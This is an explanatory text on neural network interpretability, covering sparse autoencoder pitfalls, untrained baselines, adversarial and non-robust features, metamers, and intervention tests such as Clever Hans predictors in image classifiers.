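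Researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it increased when autoencoders had more features or used fewer at a time. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trend across the 26 letters. It adds that features can also miss words without absorption. In some very sparse autoencoders, the features for a letter responded to only 9–70% of its words, and no other feature took over the rest.

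A larger autoencoder may also split one feature into several, such as one for capital L and one for small l. This does little harm, because both are easy to find and each responds to what its label describes. Absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one, is harder to notice. The top examples of a feature for words that start with S all fit its label, and only a search through words that start with S reveals the ones it misses. For most properties that matter, nobody has a list of examples to search. A feature labelled "deception" could fail to activate on one common kind of lie because that kind has its own feature, and a developer who relied on the "deception" feature to detect lies would not know.

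### Splitting neurons without a second network

Even a good autoencoder rebuilds the activations only approximately, so its features describe a slightly different model. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing each neuron of an image network into parts that add up exactly to the original neuron. The method collects the image regions that activate the neuron most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to that activation. It then groups the regions by these contributions and gives each group its own part of the neuron.

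Suppose a neuron adds up 3 × a dog unit, 2 × a violin unit and 1 × a shared unit that contributes to both. Splitting the neuron would give one part 3 × the dog unit and 0.5 × the shared unit, and the other part 2 × the violin unit and 0.5 × the shared unit. The parts always add up to the original sum, so the split cannot change the network's output. Bağcı and colleagues report that the parts respond to more coherent sets of images than whole neurons do.

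The method can divide a neuron into the wrong parts even if they sum exactly. It assumes that images represent different concepts if they activate the neuron through different earlier units. Cats and cars could activate neuron 4e:55 through different earlier units even if it detects a V shape in both. The method might then produce a cat part and a car part, and the explanation would omit the V shape.

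### Good scores for untrained networks

Whether a sparse autoencoder reveals what a model has learned is a separate question from whether its features are readable. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, addressed it with an untrained baseline, which means applying the same method to a network with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion adjustable weights, and trained autoencoders on five versions:

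- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, except that it kept the learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input;
- as a control, the trained model with new random numbers in place of a token's embedding every time the token appeared.

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features. Heap and colleagues scored the labels by the area under the curve (AUC) on a marked-token test like those Chen examined. They also measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the activations and how large the features' activations were.

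In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one, but this gap narrowed as the models grew. On the other measures, too, the trained and randomised models were broadly more similar to each other than either was to the control. The exception was how much the model's predictions suffer when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones, which allowed no comparison because a random network predicts badly in any case.

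A positional clue like the one Chen found is unlikely to explain this result, because it should have raised the control's scores too.

The features help explain the result. One feature in an untrained model responded to the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, student essays or a vehicle's documents. An untrained model still produces similar activations for the same token each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for it and a language model can describe that direction correctly. Scores fell sharply in the control, which removed this consistency.

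Heap and his co-authors offer two explanations. Language may already have the structure that sparse autoencoders look for, because each text contains only a few of the many possible words and topics, and a random network may preserve it. Alternatively, random networks may strengthen this structure or create it. Small simulations gave some support to both explanations. Multiplying data by random weights preserved the structure, and passing word embeddings through a small random network made them easier to rebuild from a few features. The researchers do not decide which explanation matters more in full-sized models.

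The trained and randomised models did differ in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, which the scores had not shown. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it stayed low, so most features responded to only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their labels well.

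In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Heap and his co-authors state that some features of trained models clearly do come from learned computation, but they object to using average scores as proof. Other work supports their view. Anthropic's 2023 study found that label scores distinguished a trained single-layer model from a random one, and a study of models trained on chess found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, doesn't correspond to a single token, so a random network has no easy way to produce a feature for it.

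### What an untrained baseline can establish

The reasoning behind the randomisation test for saliency maps applies to any explanation method. If a method scores 0.80 on a trained network and 0.78 on an untrained one, the 0.80 is weak evidence that the method has found something the network learned.

The label "the word 'papers'" is correct for the feature in the untrained model, because the feature responds to that word. The baseline shows that the feature can arise without training. It also shows that we can learn little about a model's output from a correct label, since an untrained model's output is useless however clear its features are.

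The choice of baseline also affects the comparison. The models with freshly randomised weights resembled the trained models more closely than the models from before training did, possibly because their weights were similar in size to the trained weights. A researcher who used only the model from before training as a baseline could therefore get a somewhat more favourable result.

### Randomising the autoencoder

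Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and instead randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, the directions in *V* stayed at their random starting values and only the rest was trained. In another, the weights in *W* stayed random, which largely fixed in advance what would activate each feature. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values, where 1 means the same direction.

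They compared how well each version rebuilt the activations, as a share of their variance, and how well its features could edit the model's knowledge. A successful edit copies feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. The two columns come from different designs of autoencoder:

| Version | Variance rebuilt | Editing score |
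|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions near their random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random *W* | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In a test of feature labels, features from the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and features whose directions were still near their random starting values scored 0.88. Another test used the single feature that best matched a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Features with random directions identified the concept 70% of the time, as often as fully trained features did. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

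The researchers conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but this is true mainly of the version whose directions could move during training, which is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 allows substantial learning. The versions with fully random parts did clearly worse at rebuilding and editing. Still, they scored around 0.6 for editing, so such a score proves little without a baseline.

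Their simulation is harder to dismiss because they knew the true features in advance. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of autoencoder exactly 3,200 features each. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Rare features add little to the average loss, so an autoencoder can achieve a low loss without learning them. The simulated features occurred independently, unlike those in real text, where absorption would make the problem worse.

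### Turning a visual feature down and up

Top examples are also ambiguous for sparse autoencoders trained on image networks. If a feature's top examples all show birds with pale tails, the feature could be responding to the tail's colour, the tail's pose or the bird's flight. In *From Activation to Intervention* (November 2026), Gu, Beattie and colleagues try to separate such properties by changing the feature and turning the result back into a picture.

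Their networks divide a picture into patches and compute a list of activations for each. The method multiplies one feature's activation by a factor γ in the patches where it is strongest and adds only the resulting change to the original activations:

new activations = *x* + (γ − 1) × feature activation × feature direction.

Setting γ = 0 removes the feature, and setting γ = 4 makes it four times as strong. Because the method keeps *x* itself, the autoencoder's errors do not affect the result. A separate network, trained to turn patch activations into images, then generates versions with the feature weakened or strengthened. For the pale-tailed birds, strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggests that the feature responds to colour.

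To test whether such pictures improve explanations, Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and network. They showed a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature. It then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the feature more strongly. The photographs were similar overall, and guessing would be right half the time. These are the percentages of correct answers for one of the two networks, DINOv3:

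| Evidence | Birds | Cars | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label written from the top examples | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top examples | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top examples and reconstructions | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and lowest examples | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| Top and lowest examples, and reconstructions | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Adding reconstructions to the highest- and lowest-activating examples helped in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network, but by at most 1.8 percentage points. Photographs that barely activate the feature helped more in every case, and using them requires no extra network. The reconstructions were most useful for birds and cars, where categories differ in small details.

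Adding reconstructions also didn't help when the model had only a written label to work from. In a smaller test on 200 bird features, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote a one-sentence label from the evidence and then used only that label. It was right 67.3% of the time with labels based on the top and lowest examples, and 67.1% when the labels were also based on reconstructions. When it saw the images directly, adding reconstructions raised its score from 69.4% to 72.9%. The reconstructions apparently contained information that was left out of the labels.

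Another check showed that the reconstructed images need to be interpreted with caution. The researchers fed them back into the original network to see whether the feature had changed as intended. Features of single patches moved in the right direction only 64% of the time. Features that summarise the whole picture, which the method controls by changing many patch features together, did so 87% of the time. As with a generative prior, some of what appears in a reconstruction can come from the network that generates it.

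## Patterns that networks use and people overlook

Experiments since 2014 have found that image networks respond to patterns that people ignore or cannot see, as well as ones they recognise. An explanation that looks like coloured static may therefore be accurate, even though people tend to take it for a failure of the method. They tend to trust explanations in which they recognise something, such as a synthesised image of fur or a heatmap over a bird, but this preference makes sense only if networks rely on properties that people can recognise.

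### Confident answers to meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used artificial evolution to search for images that a network would classify with high confidence. Their program changed images at random and kept the one that the network classified most confidently for each class. They had hoped for recognisable pictures. In fewer than 50 generations, the program instead produced static that a handwritten-digit classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

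AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. Changing individual pixels gave a median confidence of only 22% after 20,000 generations. A program that drew regular patterns, with symmetries and repeated shapes, reached 88% after 5,000 generations, about as high as for real photographs. People would not have guessed the classes from these patterns, but many made some sense once they knew the class. The "starfish" was orange and blue, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. An image needed only the features that distinguish a starfish from the other 999 classes.

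The confidence figures exaggerate the resemblance because they are probabilities, and the probability of one class also rises when an image looks less like the other classes. People can also read such images better than the word "meaningless" implies. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, describes a later study in which people saw images that fool networks and chose the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance. Choosing from a list is much easier than naming a picture without one, but the result shows that people can see some of the patterns when they have a reason to look for them.

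Nguyen and colleagues also tried to make the networks harder to fool by retraining them with an extra class for fooling images. The digit network was as easy to fool after 15 rounds as before. AlexNet's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%, but it had mostly learned to recognise the style of the program that drew them. It also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from a similar program into the new class.

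AlexNet dates from 2012, and nobody uses evolved stripes as ordinary input. Later experiments therefore stayed closer to photographs.

### Shape against texture

Before 2018, many researchers believed that image networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Explanation methods encouraged this belief because they often highlighted object parts in the later layers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this belief with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

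They made 1,280 such pictures by computer from photographs of 16 kinds of object. People saw each one for 0.3 seconds and chose one of the 16 names, with instructions that mentioned neither shape nor texture. Four networks classified the same pictures. All four had recognised the original objects and textures correctly, so a network that answered "elephant" had not simply failed to learn what cats look like. These are the shares of answers that matched the shape, leaving out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture:

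| | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Neuron 4e:55 in GoogLeNet may detect a V shape. Even if it does, the network as a whole followed texture in more than two-thirds of these answers. A readable, correct account of one neuron can still give the wrong impression of what decides the output.

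The networks' preference for texture over shape came largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole training collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape in 81% of cases. They also tested a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which could not recognise large shapes. The right answer was among its top five predictions 70% of the time on ordinary photographs, but only 10% of the time on repainted ones. Ordinary training had not required networks to learn shapes, because small patches of texture were usually enough to identify the object.

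These percentages describe networks designed between 2012 and 2015 and trained on 1.3 million photographs. Training on much larger collections has since made networks better at recognizing silhouettes and line drawings, as Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) note in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. But most networks in Biyu He's tests still relied on a silhouette's filling rather than its outline. Researchers are still looking for ways to make convolutional networks rely more on shape, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

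We can't use the old figures to predict how vision-language models behave, which learn from text as well as images and answer questions about pictures in words. A fair test of these models would also have to vary the question, since "Which animal is this?" and "What do you see?" could lead a model to respond to different properties of the same picture.

### A training set whose labels look wrong

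People can see texture, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also rely on patterns too faint for people to notice. They proposed that the barely visible change in an adversarial example often alters a pattern that actually helps predict the image's class. Researchers had mostly treated adversarial examples as errors.

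In their definitions, a feature is any function *f* that turns an input *x* into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The label *y* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0.

It is robust if it still does so after an adversary has made the worst possible small change δ to every input:

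average of the lowest possible *y* × *f*(*x* + δ) > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Suppose half of a collection shows cats (+1) and half shows snails (−1). An outline feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for every snail. A faint texture feature has the right sign for 90% of the pictures and the wrong sign for 10%, so its correlation with the label is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The permitted change can hardly affect the outline, but it can easily overwrite the texture:

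| Feature | Correlation before the change | Largest possible shift | After the worst change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Faint texture | 0.8 | 1.5 | −0.7 |

The outline and the faint texture are both useful features, but only the outline is robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so it doesn't favor a pair of ears over an equally predictive faint texture.

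Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real data contain such textures by building a training set with labels that look wrong. They started with a network trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a target class, changed the picture slightly until the network put it in that class, and labelled it with that class. A person would see, for example, an ordinary dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

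In one version, they chose each target at random. In the other, every picture of a given class got the same wrong target, for example "cat" for every dog. The second version is harder, because a network that learned what dogs look like to people would call them cats in the test. They repeated both on a second dataset made from ImageNet photographs:

| Training set | Correct on normal CIFAR-10 images | Correct on normal ImageNet images |
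|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 is right 10% of the time. The new networks learned to recognise real cats by training on pictures in which people see no cats, so the small changes to those pictures must have carried information about cats.

The researchers also tried to remove the faint patterns. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated photograph until its activations near the output of an adversarially trained network matched those of the training picture. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer even when its inputs contain the small changes most likely to cause an error, which discourages it from using non-robust features. Ordinary training on the altered photographs produced a network that was accurate and fairly resistant to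 attack. When the researchers matched the activations of an ordinary network instead, the altered photographs still looked more like the originals than like the training pictures, but networks trained on them were accurate and had almost no resistance.

### Real patterns, errors or artefacts

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the changes also introduced faint traces of ordinary, robust features. For the version with random targets, he estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy, which leaves most of the result unexplained. The objection is weaker for fixed targets, where the robust features point strongly to the wrong class.

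Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn from a completely mislabelled set even if nobody has altered the pictures. If a network mistakes a particular dog for a cat, something about that dog probably resembles a cat to the network, so its mistakes reveal some of what it has learned. On this view, the second network was learning from the first one's errors. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that non-robust features were all the second network could have learned this way. Their reply seems right, although it makes the experiment stronger evidence about what the first network used than about what any network would find in the photographs.

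Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) questions the definition by distinguishing features that are informative in themselves from ones that merely contain a robust feature. Suppose we add a meaningless speckle to the outline in the example above and rescale the sum. If the speckle is as easy to overwrite as the faint texture, an attack lowers the combined feature's correlation from 0.71 to −0.42. The definition therefore counts the feature as useful and non-robust, although everything useful in it comes from the outline. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this gap in the definition but pointed out that features of this kind could not have produced their results, because a network that learned them from dogs labelled "cat" would not recognise real cats.

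Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that contain no useful pattern. His program altered a picture so that one network would misclassify it, while ten other networks trained on the same task would still classify it correctly. This should exclude any pattern the networks have in common. He then repeated the training experiment with fixed targets:

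| Method of altering pictures | Fooled the original network | Fooled a newly trained network | Accuracy on normal images after training on the altered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Both methods produced images that fooled the original network almost every time, but a new network learned something about real objects only when trained on images from the standard method. Nakkiran also trained a network to tell black pictures from white ones, with a little noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule for this task would withstand changes of up to 0.9 on his scale, but the trained network failed after a change of 0.01. It had been robust early in training and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels, which a faint pattern in the data could not explain.

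Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never meant to trace every adversarial example to a useful feature. They also thought the new results supported their account, because the changes that did not fool other networks were the same ones those networks learned nothing from. Later work draws on both sides. *Ignition Phase* (2025) still attributes networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples mainly to non-robust features, while *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes samples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

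Buckner argues that a pattern can be an artefact, as well as a real pattern or an error. An artefact is produced systematically by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. The horn itself hasn't changed, but a listener who understands the effect can use it to calculate the train's speed. Similarly, the faint patterns a network uses could reliably predict which images are classed as cats and still mislead a scientist who took them for properties of cats.

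Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but also "grue", a made-up term for things that are green before some future date and blue after it. The evidence fits both descriptions, so something else must explain why people expect emeralds to stay green. W. V. Quine's answer was that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that had served their ancestors well. Networks have no such history, and may settle on properties that seem as unnatural to us as "grue". Buckner does not conclude that scientists should ignore such properties. Many birds see colours in each other's plumage that people cannot, and those colours are still real.

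He recommends finding out which kinds of network and training produce which patterns, and trusting a pattern more if very different methods detect it. Adversarial examples that fool one network can also fool another, which is some evidence of this kind. The evidence would be stronger if the networks differed more, because networks trained in similar ways on the same photographs could share an artefact.

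### Five per cent of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) removed pixels from pictures to find a small set that was enough on its own for a confident answer. On CIFAR-10, their program repeatedly masked the pixel whose loss least reduced the network's confidence, until only 5% remained, about 51 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture. These kept their original colours, and the rest became a uniform background.

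For one of the networks, ResNet20, the results were:

| Network trained on | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 92.5% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3% |

Four people shown only the selected pixels identified the class correctly 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for full images. The researchers use the term overinterpretation for cases where networks find strong evidence for a class but people see nothing relevant. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed on average about 9% of a picture's pixels to be at least 90% confident, and those pixels tended to lie near the borders. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they lay in the sky.

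Carter and colleagues take the success of the retrained networks as proof that the sparse pixels are valid statistical signals in the data. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the first network helped to select the pixels in both the training and test pictures. The selection itself can therefore reveal that network's answer, much as the mistakes did in Wallace's experiment. Different networks also evidently need different pixels. When pictures were reduced to the pixels selected for another network, ResNet18, that network classified 95% of them correctly, but a separately trained copy managed only 26%.

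The result is better supported as a description of one network, but even then it shows only that 51 pixels can be enough for the right answer. The network may not rely on those pixels when given the whole picture. It might do equally well without them, just as covering one of two cats may leave the "cat" score unchanged.

The selected sets were consistently smaller for pictures that the network got wrong, which suggests that relying on very little evidence is a practical problem. Averaging several networks made the sets larger, and so did hiding a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing. For ResNet20, hiding pixels lowered accuracy on normal pictures from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged ones from 69.4% to 75.5%. The networks and benchmarks in this study are now old, but later tests of internal layers found a similar mismatch with human vision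 in models trained on larger collections.

### Different to people, equal to the network

Two inputs are metamers for a system if they differ physically but produce the same response in it. Some mixtures of coloured light are metamers for people, who cannot tell them apart. Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks by recording one layer's activations for a natural image, then changing random noise until it produced almost the same activations. They added no penalty for looking unnatural. The later layers also responded almost identically to the two inputs, so the network gave them the same label.

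Suppose a layer consists of one unit that computes 2*a* + *b*, where *a* is the strength of an outline and *b* the strength of a texture. A picture with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives 2, and so does one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, even though the second has no outline. Similarly, if a picture produces the same activations in a layer as a photo of a cat but doesn't look like a cat to people, the layer doesn't record what people need to recognise a cat.

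People sorted the images into 16 categories. For ten vision models, including five trained on larger datasets, they easily recognised metamers from the early layers but did little better than chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Two speech models gave similar results when people had to identify a word in a sound clip. Models trained without labels did too, so the effect is not simply a result of training with class labels.

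Training models on repainted photographs made them rely more on shape, but their metamers were just as hard for people to recognise as those of ordinary models. A network can therefore classify a cat with elephant skin as a cat, as people do, and still respond to an image that looks like static as it would to a photograph of a cat.

Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too. This is compatible with the finding that networks share non-robust features, because networks can use some of the same faint patterns and still differ in what they ignore. Feather and colleagues also considered whether each person might have private metamers that nobody else would recognise. Nobody can test this directly, because the method requires access to every activation. They think private metamers are probably not inevitable in a system that recognises things, since changes to training and design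 made the models' metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognise.

*MAME* brings people's perceptual judgements into the search for metamers. Passing the metamer test would prove little by itself, because a model that merely copied its input would also pass. Its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

### Readable or faithful

These results mean that the penalties and priors that make feature visualisations of an ordinary network readable may also remove patterns the network uses. An explanation that keeps these patterns may be accurate but look like noise.

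Suppose a network's "cat" score is *o* + 3*t*, where *o* is the strength of an outline and *t* that of a faint texture. A program maximises

*o* + 3*t* − 0.5(*o*² + *kt*²),

where *k* sets how strongly the penalty discourages the texture. The best image has *o* = 1 and *t* = 3/*k*. With *k* = 1, the texture is three times as strong as the outline, and the image looks like static. With *k* = 30, the texture shrinks to 0.1 and a clean outline remains. Viewers would prefer the second image and conclude that the network looks for outlines, although the texture has three times the weight.

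Experiments with real networks show the same trade-off. When Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images by gradient ascent, adding a penalty made the images more recognisable but slightly lowered the network's confidence. Feather and colleagues found that a smoothness penalty made metamers easier to recognise, though still much harder than photographs. They left such penalties out of their main experiments because penalties can hide how far a model differs from people. Carter and colleagues conclude that a faithful explanation has to show any nonsensical patterns a model relies on, and that an explanation favouring what people expect may persuade them that the model works as intended.

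The same difficulty affects counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the output. For example, a rejected applicant might be told that the bank would have approved her loan if her income had been £2,000 higher. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and Explanation*, point out that this is formally equivalent to an adversarial example, which also describes a change to the input that alters the output. The two differ in whether people can attach a meaning to the change. People understand what £2,000 more income means, but they can't interpret a list of tiny adjustments to thousands of pixels, even if it describes the network just as accurately.

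Ilyas and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot solve this with better explanation methods alone and have to change how they train the network. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) reports that people can directly visualise the features of adversarially trained networks. They can also approximately reconstruct an image from such a network's activations, as one would expect if the network had kept more of what people see. In Feather and colleagues' tests, adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise than the smoothness penalty did.

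Adversarial training commonly reduces accuracy on normal images, because it prevents the network from using patterns that help. It also leaves some patterns that people can't interpret. Metamers from the last layers of adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs, and Carter and colleagues found that one such network could confidently classify sparse, meaningless sets of pixels.

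Adversarial training produces a different network from ordinary training. A developer who is free to choose between them can use the adversarially trained network and explain it with its own readable images. But if the ordinary network stays in use, those images may show features it doesn't rely on.

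## Testing whether the model relies on a feature

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, and a commission of experts appeared to confirm his ability. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer, and found that Hans got it wrong when the questioner did not. Hans had been relying on cues in the questioner's posture. Šekrst and Geld retell the story to warn that a correct answer does not show how the horse, or a model, arrived at it.

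Between 2016 and 2019, many researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read properties such as sentence length from a language model's activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* credits this work with a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but warns that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but researchers need an intervention like Pfungst's to test whether the model uses it.

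### The test, step by step

Suppose an observer believes that a network recognises cats by their fur. A test of this belief has four steps:

1. State the feature precisely enough that someone else could add or remove it. "Fur" will do, but "a cat-like look" will not.
2. Predict how the output will change. If the network relies on fur, removing it should lower the "cat" score.
3. Change only that feature, for instance by editing a photograph so that the cat is hairless but keeps its outline, its colour and its background.
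4. Make a control change of equal size, such as retouching an equally large area of the sofa behind the cat, and compare the two effects.

The control matters because editing a picture can change the output for reasons unrelated to the feature. If removing the fur lowers the score by 0.5 and retouching the sofa lowers it by 0.4, most of the first drop probably comes from the retouching itself, and the fur may account for only about 0.1.

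The result also depends on the picture. Removing the fur slightly lowers the invented unit's activation for a furry cat but makes no difference for a round-faced dog, where the activation is already 0. So testing one picture is not enough to establish what a network relies on in general.

Experimenters can change the input by covering part of it, by editing it or by generating a counterfactual image, which differs from the original in whatever would alter the answer. They can also leave the input alone and change the network, either by deleting a unit, which means holding its activation at a fixed value such as zero, or by amplifying it. Changing the input tests whether the network relies on a feature, while changing the network tests whether it relies on a unit. The two tests can disagree. Let A and B be units that respond to pointed outlines, and F a unit that responds to fur:

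| The network's "cat" score | After removing the outline from the picture | After setting A to zero |
|---|---|---|
| A | Falls | Falls |
| The larger of A and B | Falls | Stays the same |
| F | Stays the same | Stays the same |

In the second network, someone who only deleted A could wrongly conclude that the network ignores outlines.

### Noodles and baseballs

An activation atlas is a map of the patterns that a layer of a network responds to. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues made one in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) by running a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recording a layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged the resulting million lists of numbers on a plane, with similar lists close together, and laid a grid over them. For each cell, they averaged the activations and synthesised an image for the average. They also used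 gradients to estimate which class each cell supported most.

The researchers compared the cells that support "wok" with those that support "frying pan". Some differences were expected, such as the rounder, deeper shape of woks. But some cells on the wok side looked like noodles. This suggested that pasting noodles into the corner of a photograph of a frying pan might change the network's answer to "wok".

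They tested this and several similar predictions with sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the class in question. They also pasted in a patch of random noise to check whether a patch worked only by hiding part of the original object. The chosen patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two out of five photographs, and in about half with the most effective corner and size. OpenAI, which did the work with researchers at Google, reports success rates of 45% for the noodles and up to 93% for other patches.

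The network had probably learned a real pattern in its training pictures, because the researchers suspect that noodles appeared in more of the wok pictures than the frying pan pictures. The noise patch is a reasonable control for covering part of a picture, but a patch of salad would also have shown whether the network responded to noodles in particular or to any food that people might cook in a wok.

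The atlas also led to a prediction that hardly anyone would have made without it, whereas many people could have guessed that noodles go with woks. One of its synthesised images seemed to combine the red stitching of a baseball with the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. This suggested that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale could change the network's answer to "great white shark". When the researchers added a small baseball, it did. A larger baseball changed the answer to "baseball".

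These are selected successes from one network. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* acknowledges that some comparisons between classes reveal no such patch, and that some synthesised images suggest patches that have little or no effect, which is a good reason to test each suggestion before believing it.

### Tags on horses and letters on X-rays

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, which summarised small patches of each photograph by a fixed procedure and passed the summary to a linear model. The two recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

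The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the other classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner of the picture, which contained a copyright tag. The researchers found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection. Nobody had noticed them when the collection became a standard benchmark.

The researchers then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The network served as a control, because an edit that damaged the horse itself would probably have affected both classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier therefore needed the tag to recognise that particular horse. The tag could also produce the answer without a horse. When the researchers added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's answer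 changed to "horse".

Four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have relied on something else in those. Lapuschkin and his co-authors grouped the heatmaps of all the horse photographs by similarity. One group highlighted horses with riders, another highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding competition, and two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A model can therefore rely on different features in different pictures to reach the same answer.

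The same sorting revealed that the neural network had learned to treat strips of plain blue at the edges of a picture as evidence of an aeroplane. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers' software had filled in the missing edges, and photographs of aeroplanes tended to get blue strips. Changing how the software filled the edges strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed this fault when they inspected the heatmaps by eye.

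DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, added a stricter control. Earlier studies had reported that networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, but they had often taken the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different sources, so a network could succeed by recognising the source. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way, with positive X-rays from a collection of 408 gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negative ones from a collection of more than 112,000 from a single American hospital. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

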